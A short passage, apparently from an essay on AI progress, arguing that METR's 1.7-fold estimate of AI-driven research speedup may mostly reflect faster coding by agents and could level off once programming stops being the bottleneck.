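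Even if METR's estimate is right, it can't settle this disagreement, because it covers everything that speeds up a company's research. Agents that write code in minutes instead of days would speed up progress even if they chose experiments no better than people do. If much of the 1.7-fold speedup comes from faster coding, the speedup will level off once programming no longer holds researchers back, and further gains will depend on choosing better experiments.
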